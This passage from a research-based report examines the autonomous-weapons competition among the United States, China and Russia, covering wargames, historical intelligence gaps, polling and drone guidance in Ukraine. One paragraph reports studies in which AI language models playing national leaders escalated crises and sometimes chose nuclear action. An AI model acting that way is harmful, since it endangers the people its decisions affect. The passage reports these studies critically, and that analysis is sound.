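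Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to lead to more small clashes between equally powerful countries, and any of these clashes could escalate. They also expect that a powerful country could invade a weak one with little domestic backlash. The defenders, unable to kill enemy soldiers on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism and assassination. Fewer soldiers and reporters on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses to war crimes.

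Decent evidence supports the first step. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, reviews studies which found that American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But sending a surveillance drone is far less serious than starting a war, and the tripling in the example above is invented. The effect should also be larger in democracies, where voters can punish leaders for casualties. Autonomy would weaken that restraint, which many authoritarian governments hardly face.

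Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose requiring a substantial human presence wherever autonomous weapons are used in combat, partly so that the side that starts a war still risks its own soldiers' lives. An elected government would find it very hard to tell soldiers' families that it had sent the soldiers for this reason when it could have sent machines.

### Spread to smaller states and armed groups

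Small states and armed groups can also obtain the commercial technology that lets large powers copy one another. Altmann and Sauer noted that the price of laser sensors for self-driving cars had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred. They also pointed out that an armed group doesn't need the reliability that a professional army demands. For example, a terrorist who wants to kill people in a crowd doesn't need software that can tell soldiers from civilians.

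Export controls on computer chips would do little to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second, far below the limit of 4,800 trillion that the United States set on chip exports in 2023. They expect good military training data to be scarce instead, which would slow the spread of weapons that can distinguish between targets more than the spread of crude ones.

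Small wars can in turn feed the rivalry between large powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe regional and civil wars as testing grounds. When a weapon succeeds in one, every major power sees what is possible, and none wants to be the last to have it. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. The researchers also worry about the effect of autonomous weapons on proxy wars. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow could deny involvement, restrain the side they backed and take hours over decisions, but faster weapons leave less time for this.

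Kempkey and colleagues' most striking figures come from Mexico, where drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. These figures show how fast armed drones can spread, but they provide little evidence about autonomy because, as the researchers acknowledge, human skill is what has passed from war zones to criminals so far. They also warn that they estimate the direction of each effect, not its size. They add that whether testing weapons in small wars makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

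### Where the critics disagree

These writers agree that competition is dangerous but disagree about why, so they propose different remedies. Scharre thinks better testing would remove much of the danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think more capable weapons would increase it. Altmann and Sauer's position is somewhere in between, because a reliable drone is less likely to mistake sunlight for a missile, but testing at home cannot show how it will interact with an enemy's software.

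They also disagree about which wars to worry about. Altmann and Sauer fear accidental escalation, which they say would occur only if both sides had autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a war in which only one side has them as one of the main dangers, because it's the kind that a government could start most easily.

Altmann and Sauer wanted countries to agree to a binding ban while none was far ahead. Seven years later, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also considered a ban ideal but thought the time for a complete one was passing. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre calls a total ban unrealistic and prefers military versions of the circuit breaker. He also rejects the term "arms race", at least as scholars define it, and thinks "security dilemma" fits better.

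### What happened in RAND's wargame

Nobody has observed two autonomous forces facing each other in a real crisis, so researchers have used wargames. The best-known is described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from RAND, an American research institute. The players had AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

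Part of the explanation may be that the players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings to show resolve. This is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Because the driver can no longer swerve, the threat is more believable, but a mistake is also harder to correct. The tactic works even less well with software because the other side can't see the setting, so a navy that secretly hands control to its drones runs the full risk of an accident without deterring anyone.

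The RAND researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. An officer who sees an enemy frigate turn away after a tense hour may recognise an offer to end the standoff, while software that tracks positions and speeds may register only a change of course.

One game shows that such a sequence is possible but not that it is likely. The organisers of any game about future weapons must decide how the machines will behave, so their assumptions about speed partly determine the result. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

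Some newer experiments replace the human players with AI language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models acted as national leaders. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful moves were more common. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. These are reasons not to let such models manage a crisis, but the models are now old, and a model that advises a president is very different from the software that steers a drone.

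### Could autonomy make war less likely?

The strongest reply to the critics is that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing people and gives a government less reason to retaliate, as Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues in *Wargame of Drones*. The paper opens with two incidents on the Turkish border. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

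Two incidents can't establish this, since the second may have angered Russia more partly because it was the second. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a set of games in which teams of national security professionals responded to the loss of an American military aircraft. He chose at random whether the aircraft had a crew and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference between the teams' responses was probably due to the crew. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and no team that lost a drone did. A separate survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

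That difference is unusually clear, and random assignment makes it better evidence on the question it tested than RAND's single game. But the participants knew that nobody had died, and they faced no angry public. A real case is consistent with the result. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard and said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

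In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which draws on the games, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. He writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", a phrase quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. A government can show its anger by shooting down a drone, where once it might have had to choose between protesting and killing a pilot.

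Whether this makes a major war more or less likely depends on which effect is larger. Suppose two rivals have 10 incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 5% chance of turning into a war. The chance of at least one war in the year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. (These figures are far too high for any real pair of countries, but they make the comparison easy to see.) Now suppose drones replace the crewed aircraft and cut the chance per incident to 1%:

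| Incidents a year | Chance that each leads to war | Chance of war in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10, crewed | 5% | 40% |
| 30, drones | 1% | 26% |
| 60, drones | 1% | 45% |

The two effects balance at about 51 drone incidents. Lin-Greenberg's games help to estimate the middle column but are much less useful for estimating the first, which is the one that worries Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Both sides could be right about the part they have studied.

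Drones may also prevent wars through surveillance. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2020 proposal by Thomas Mahnken and two co-authors for "deterrence by detection", in which drones spot an opponent's preparations early enough for the defender to move forces into place. An attacker who can't achieve surprise has less reason to attack. Staying out of the competition is also risky. In another RAND study, written for the US Air Force, researchers concluded that American deterrence would probably suffer if the country fell behind in new technology and in the ideas for using it. They also found that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, which is a reason to doubt that autonomous weapons alone would bring about a war. But they warned that several technologies acting together could make the familiar causes worse.

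Restraint after the loss of a drone can also weaken deterrence. During the Cold War, a few thousand American troops in West Berlin could not have held the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed many of them, and that made a larger American response believable. A garrison of drones wouldn't have the same effect, because if nobody retaliates for a lost machine, an attacker can destroy machines at little risk. This fits the finding in RAND's 2020 game that crewed systems may deter better. The players also thought that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones need not look like a weaker commitment, so drones might reassure an ally even if an enemy was willing to shoot at them.

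Lin-Greenberg's theory and his 2022 games concern remotely piloted drones, with a person deciding when to shoot. They are good evidence of how governments react to losing a machine, but not of how they react when a machine kills someone. If an autonomous drone sinks a patrol boat with its crew, the country that lost the sailors has as much reason to retaliate as if a pilot had fired, and its leaders may not believe the other side if it blames a software mistake.

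## The argument that the rival's edge is overstated

Supporters of rapid fielding and critics of the competition both tend to assume that rivals are moving fast. Sceptics doubt this because governments have often overestimated their opponents' weapons, and because Chinese and Russian forces have their own problems with autonomy. If the sceptics are right, a country could take serious risks to match an advantage its rival doesn't have.

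### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In July 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new Bison bomber in a flypast near Moscow. American observers counted 28 aircraft. According to the usual account, ten flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more. American analysts then estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and projected that the Soviet Union would have 600 to 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. It turned out to have fewer than 200. In 1956 Congress had given the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested.

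The "missile gap" followed, with American intelligence agencies estimating in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four in operation, while the United States had several dozen.

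Both errors had much the same cause. Analysts knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce but not what they were producing, and they assumed something close to the worst. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most money, also tended to give the highest estimates.

Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. After the embarrassment of the missile gap, American agencies also underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force for much of the 1960s. So analysts should not automatically discount every alarming estimate. It is more useful to ask whether an estimate describes what the rival has or only what it could build. Many claims about Chinese autonomy describe only what China could build.

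### What Chinese military writers worry about

Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study concentrated on the 59 articles that discussed obstacles to military AI. Officers or researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

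Many of their complaints were about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the armed forces still kept some records on paper. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training weapons, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Other writers had nearly the same worries as American testers. They said that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, or that an enemy could fool its software with specially designed inputs. Some feared that people would lose control of AI systems and that this could escalate a conflict.

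Most of the writers also thought the United States was ahead. Bresnick said on the Lawfare podcast that Americans worry that China is catching up, while in China "they worry that they are still behind us".

This is good evidence that Chinese experts are not uniformly reckless, but it has limits. Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such doubts are. Researchers who want bigger budgets have reason to say that China is behind, although criticising the PLA too openly may damage their careers. The articles are also at least four years old, and AI has improved enormously since then. Above all, most of the writers doubted that the technology was ready but still wanted China to build these systems, because they saw them as its best chance of overtaking the United States.

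More recent evidence comes from the PLA's official newspaper. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches to count articles saying that a human commander keeps the final authority over AI. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but the number of articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that made the point about commanders grew only from just under 5% to about 6%.

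The newspaper prints what the leadership authorises, so the count measures the official line, not what officers believe. That line also allows commanders to delegate limited tasks to machines as long as they can intervene, so even a drone that picks its own targets inside a set area might well satisfy it.

### What China declares and what it buys

China told the United Nations in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its extremely narrow definition covered only weapons that act without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and teach themselves to exceed human expectations. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still build almost any useful autonomous weapon.

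In November 2024 Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The analyst Larry Wortzel, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), contrasted this with PLA writings that push for autonomous systems at lower levels of command. The two positions are compatible, and American policy also combines them. Wortzel worried mainly that an enemy in a crisis might misjudge which Chinese systems were under human control.

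Evidence of actual programmes is harder to dismiss than articles and declarations. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Many gave suppliers only three to six months. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another request, for software that would use a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed combat aircraft designed to fly themselves alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

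A military holding back on principle would not behave like this. But a request doesn't show that the PLA has what it wants. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked. They also found no requests for major weapons and left most autonomous vehicles for a later study. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concluded that nobody can accurately measure from open sources how far the PLA has integrated AI. According to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), China's most ambitious target is to match or exceed American military capabilities by the middle of the century.

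### Russia's looser practice

Russia has long argued at the United Nations that existing law is sufficient and autonomous weapons need no new treaty. In 2023 it gave the UN talks a paper on how its armed forces would use AI in weapons, so NSCAI's complaint that Russia had published nothing like Directive 3000.09 is no longer quite true. The paper keeps people responsible and in control, but is much vaguer than the Directive about what control means.

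Russia has used the V2U drone against Ukraine, and some analysts think the drone chooses its own targets. A government could reconcile this with the paper by saying that the commander who chose the search area was in control. This makes Russia the better example of a rival with loose rules, but it is less clear that Russia gains from them, because it also sent robots to Syria before they worked.

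### Would an authoritarian ruler trust the machines?

The Soviet "dead hand" is a useful test of Robert Work's expectation that authoritarian rulers would delegate more to machines because they distrust their own people. Rendall and colleagues mention it as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. Soviet engineers designed it to order retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Those leaders considered making it fully automatic, but the version they deployed left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

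Events in China in 2026 are a better argument for Work's side. In January the defence ministry announced investigations of the country's top general and the head of its joint staff. Only one of the six men Xi appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the armed forces remains. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want software that advises on decisions partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement, and the shortage of experienced commanders gives it another reason.

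Lim doubts that this will work. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong reason to exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Xi's government has noticed part of the problem, and warned against "fabricated training results" in disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025. But as Lim points out, the problem affects headquarters software much more than weapons. A drone that recognises ships from camera images, for example, doesn't rely on officers' reports.

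A ruler's willingness to use autonomous weapons probably depends on whose decisions the machine would make. A ruler may like software that replaces the discretion of a disloyal officer, because it lets headquarters send orders straight to the drones, but has good reason to dislike software that could start a war without the ruler's approval. Xi might let 80 drones divide up a list of targets he has approved, but not let them decide whether to fire on an American destroyer near Taiwan. Bresnick, in *China bets big on military AI*, adds that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of advisory software, since a good recommendation is of little use to a commander who must wait for permission.

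### Is it an arms race?

Heather Roff, a specialist in military ethics, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that the phrase "AI arms race" was a mistake. AI is a set of techniques with many uses, so an army that adopts it to schedule repairs isn't accumulating weapons, and calling this a race may encourage rivalry. In a 2021 article, Paul Scharre used a common scholarly definition of an arms race, in which at least two countries increase military spending unusually fast in response to each other. He found that military AI took up too small a share of defence budgets to qualify.

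The American request for 2027 weakens both arguments. A 240-fold increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would be abnormal, and so would the much smaller increase that a House committee approved. Roff's objection is weaker here because the group buys armed drones as well as software.

An arms race requires both sides to compete, though. China publishes no comparable figure, and most of the Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues studied were small. The motives on each side look more like those of a race, since the Pentagon declares one in its strategy and many of the Chinese requests are for ways to find American ships or counter American satellites. On the public evidence, the United States has tried to move quickly, but nobody has shown that Chinese spending jumped in response. If it did, the competition would fit Scharre's definition of an arms race.

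### How citing a rival changes public opinion

Mentioning rivals wins support, so politicians have a reason to do it whatever the rivals are doing. Michael Horowitz tested the effect on support in two online experiments, published in Research & Politics in 2016. He randomly assigned Americans to read different things about autonomous weapons before saying whether they supported them. Some were given no context. Others read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops, or that foreign countries or armed groups were developing them. With no context, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Support for developing the weapons was significantly higher among people who read that others were doing so.

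Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had told some people the weapons were no more effective than others, and that real voters hear about such issues from politicians who frame them.

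Horowitz and Carpenter were partly arguing about international law. The Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty applies, and Horowitz had said it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons violated it. Carpenter has a point on the legal question, since what people will accept under pressure may differ from what they think is right. But Horowitz's method is the right one for finding out what happens when an official cites a rival, because it imitates what the official does.

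Horowitz used volunteers who did not represent the whole population, so the later results matter. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that grew out of NSCAI. Again 48% opposed AI-enabled weapons, and 39% supported them. When Gallup asked about a case where another country was developing them, support rose to 53%, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%. Axios reported these figures under the headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), although the article describes the question as one about "another country".

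*AI on the Battlefield?* reports a later experiment with 2,500 Americans. Support for autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them, but it also rose when they learned that allies were. Fear can't easily explain the second result. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, suggest that some opposition reflects doubts about whether the weapons would work. If so, people may take a rival's or an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons work.

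In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent made no significant difference to support for using autonomous weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect support, in similar ways across the four countries.

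In Gallup's figures, citing a rival raised support for autonomous weapons from 39% to 53%, turning a minority into a majority. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries already have the technology. The figures don't support a claim that strong, since 47% still declined to support the weapons. But an official can produce this shift with a claim that voters can't check. The missile gap was useful to Kennedy in an election even though it didn't exist.

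Such claims can also reinforce each other. An American official who cites Chinese drones to win money from Congress gives a Chinese general something to cite in Beijing. More encouragingly, in *AI on the Battlefield?*, competition from other countries had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit these weapons, so a politician could cite the rival and still find voters willing to back an agreement.

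Opinion outside the United States is less clear. An Ipsos poll of 28 countries, reported in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), found 62% of respondents opposed to autonomous weapons and 21% in favour. An earlier poll for the same campaign, cited by Amnesty International, found more opposition in China (60%) and Russia (59%) than in the United States (52%). Rosendorf's group, by contrast, found the Chinese more supportive than Americans. The campaign asked about the weapons in general, while Rosendorf's group described particular uses, which may explain part of the difference.

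For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, in January 2026. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country. Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were also, unexpectedly, more supportive, perhaps because they thought it too dangerous to leave to others. These are only correlations, but they fit the experiments.

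### A small chance of a decisive gap

Planners can accept most of the sceptics' evidence and still want to prepare, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and the resulting defeat would cost $10 trillion. A programme that cut the chance to 3% would be worth up to $200 billion, even though the rival would probably not have gained the advantage even without the programme.

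This is a strong argument, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 shows why nobody should treat the unlikely as impossible. But an arms programme, unlike house insurance, may make disaster more likely, because it may alarm the rival. Suppose the same programme raises the chance of a different war, one costing $5 trillion, by three percentage points. That adds $150 billion in expected losses and leaves the programme worth at most $50 billion, which one more percentage point would wipe out. All these probabilities are invented, and real planners have little better to go on. Anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can therefore justify almost any budget this way.

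The argument is more useful for choosing between kinds of insurance. Defences against drones protect a country whether or not its rival's drones are any good, and they usually threaten the rival less than new attacking forces do. Better information may be cheaper still. In the 1950s Lockheed built the first 20 airframes for the U-2 spy plane for roughly $20 million, and U-2 photographs did more to dispel fears of a bomber gap than an extra $900 million for the Air Force. Aircraft can't photograph a drone's software, though. The PLA's procurement requests were a partial substitute and were free to read online, but they have since been taken down.

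## What recent wars and trials show about military advantage

Combat tests a weapon harder than a parade or a procurement request does, because an enemy is trying to make it fail. Russia and Ukraine have used self-guiding drones in combat since at least 2023. Both have gained from them, but neither has stayed ahead for long. Nearly all the measured gain comes from software that follows a target a person has already chosen. There is much less evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

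### How jamming pushed both sides towards self-guidance

The most common weapon in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, during which the pilot can't steer it. Terrain can also cut the link, for example when a drone diving at a trench drops behind a hill. Ukraine's jammers interfere with its own drones too.

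Self-guidance in the last stretch of flight lets the pilot choose the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and activates a lock. The software then steers the drone to that point even if the link to the pilot fails. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch to a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area. How well self-guidance works depends largely on how far away the software can recognise a target. CSIS reports that this distance grew from 300 metres, roughly the edge of the jammed zone, to an average of 1 kilometre in combat.

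Because the pilot picks the target, a drone with a VGI-9 is still only semi-autonomous.

Automated targeting worked poorly at first. Russia's Lancet, an explosive drone that circles until its operator finds a target, had trouble with its lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report from the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Russia and Ukraine both had enough trouble with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 that they concentrated on fibre-optic drones instead.

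Armies can also counter jamming without weapons that guide themselves. When Russia attacked vehicles and railways deep inside Ukraine in early 2026, its drones relied mainly on Starlink satellite terminals and on mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit a satellite-related upgrade (Militarnyi, *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, 2026).

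### What the hit rates are worth

Bondar's March 2025 paper for CSIS reports that self-guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. The manufacturers sell such systems, and the officers want allies to pay for more of them. The software and jammers the paper describes are now nearly two years old.

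The size of the gain also depends on which pilots the comparison uses. An unnamed Ukrainian official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put the hit rate of piloted drones in 2024 at 30–50%, after a decline.

| Type of drone | Share that succeed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted, most missions | 10–15% | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
| Piloted by highly skilled operators | 30–50% | Frontline operators, to CSIS |
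| Piloted, summer 2024 | 30–50% | Ukrainian official, in GZERO Media |
| Self-guided in the last stretch | 70–80% | Officers and manufacturers, to CSIS |

Software that hits 75% of the time hits five times as often as an ordinary pilot who hits 15% of the time, but not quite twice as often as a skilled one who hits 40%. If a piloted drone costs $500 and the guidance software adds $200 (both invented figures), each hit costs about $3,300 with the ordinary pilot, $1,250 with the skilled one and $930 with the software. An army with excellent pilots therefore saves far less per hit by buying the software. For Ukraine, which is short of people, the main benefit may be that operators can learn to use these systems in half an hour to a day.

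The 70–80% success rate may also exclude drones that never got close enough to lock on. If only 60% of launched drones lock on and 80% of those hit, the success rate per launch is 48%. Ukrainian forces count a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point as a success, which may be close enough for a trench but not for a tank.

Soldiers disagree about how well AI targeting works. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, said of a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it". Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was still "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Manufacturers, by contrast, say their systems can hit targets moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour.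 Bohdan has no commercial interest in the technology, unlike the manufacturers, but he may have tried an older or worse product.

Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in quantity in 2024, when it ordered 10,000, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered in all. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025. The outlet expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but better guidance alone would not achieve that. If half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would be 2 to 2.5 times as high. To reach twelve times, Ukraine would also need five or six times as many drones.

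Larger totals are even less useful for judging autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said that drone deliveries to the army had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025*, 2026). Neither figure separates self-guiding drones from piloted ones, and each man was promoting a programme he had a stake in.

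### Strikes behind the front

Ukraine's best claim to an advantage in 2026 is its drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres to attack Russian supply vehicles. According to the commentary site Trench Art, AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and these longer-range, fixed-wing drones in 2026. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the defence ministry says that the drones navigate without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, and that the onboard computer takes over from the operator for the final approach.

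An intermediate-range strike drone costs thousands of dollars, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary by a research intern at RSIS, a Singapore institute. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that one of the main models, the Hornet, comes from an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

Analysts counted 130 of these medium-range strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026, when Russia suffered its first net loss of territory in years. RSIS credits the campaign with tilting the war in Ukraine's favour and finds that Russian jamming has not kept up. Ukraine's Hornet drones probably helped, but 130 strikes is about four a day along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, although analysts surely miss some. Russian forces had also lost much of their access to Starlink in February, which would have hampered them even without the drone strikes.

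The drones that the commentary calls "immune" to jamming are immune only to jamming of the radio link. Truck crews can still use smoke, decoys, nets and guns against them, although protecting every kilometre of road this way would be very expensive.

A drone can also fly itself without choosing its own target. A Russian security source quoted by Janes said that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia itself follow pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those aimed at high-value objectives. If the source is right, Ukraine keeps people involved in some of the strikes where a mistake would waste the most.

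### Combat data and the Avengers system

Recognition software learns from examples, and the war in Ukraine supplies them. Ukraine's defence ministry built a system called Avengers that searches video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian equipment. In 2024 the ministry said Avengers was detecting about 12,000 items a week. People decide what to do about each detection, so Avengers is not itself a weapon. The ministry's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many vehicles the software missed and how many it reported that weren't there. If five drones each film the same tank on four days, the system could count it 20 times.

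In March 2026 Ukraine opened battlefield data to its partners for training AI. The data may prove more valuable than any single drone, because combat footage is one of the few inputs a rival can't buy online. But Russia is also filming the war. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that by October the Russian defence ministry had given more than 40 organisations access to a database of drone footage, with a standard scheme for labelling its contents. That figure comes from a deputy defence minister. The ministry plans to put the trained software into combat drones later, so there are no results to judge yet.

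Neither country can easily use this data to get ahead of the other. Both may have an advantage over countries that have not fought such a war, including China and the United States, unless they share the data.

### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody was steering it. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives their reasons, citing The New York Times. The drone was flying in a group of about six, which carried cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. They contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), Nvidia does not sell these in Russia, but buyers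 can get them through resale markets. The Russians had not encrypted the software, so Ukrainian experts could view the stored terrain images and, they said, see what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russia as reckless, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. But its reporters photographed the computers inside two similar drones, and a missing antenna is hard to explain if a pilot was flying by radio.

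It is less clear how much of the targeting the software did. Investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks out an object there, such as a propane tank. If the operator chose this petrol station, the software may have selected only which part of it to hit, much as a semi-autonomous missile can. But if the drone would have attacked any tank it recognised in the area, it was an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

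The strike in which an AI-guided Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine is poor evidence of a military advantage. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments.

Flying without a radio link has one clear benefit, because detectors that listen for a drone's signals can't detect it. Three days before the attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, warned of this in 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* and said that Russia was already using such Molniyas in large numbers. But Ukrainian interceptor drones had shot some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). General Cherry,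 which makes the interceptors, released video of a shootdown and has an obvious interest in the publicity.

Dubow (2026) argues in the opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia is becoming a leader in drones that select their own targets by investing in narrow military uses, even though it lags badly in the most advanced AI models. He is right that a drone doesn't need a giant model to recognise a propane tank. But it is premature to call Russia a leader, since Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea. Neither government has published a hit rate for these drones, so outsiders can't compare them with drones whose targets are chosen by a pilot.

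### How long each lead lasted

| Step | Who was first | What the other side did | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
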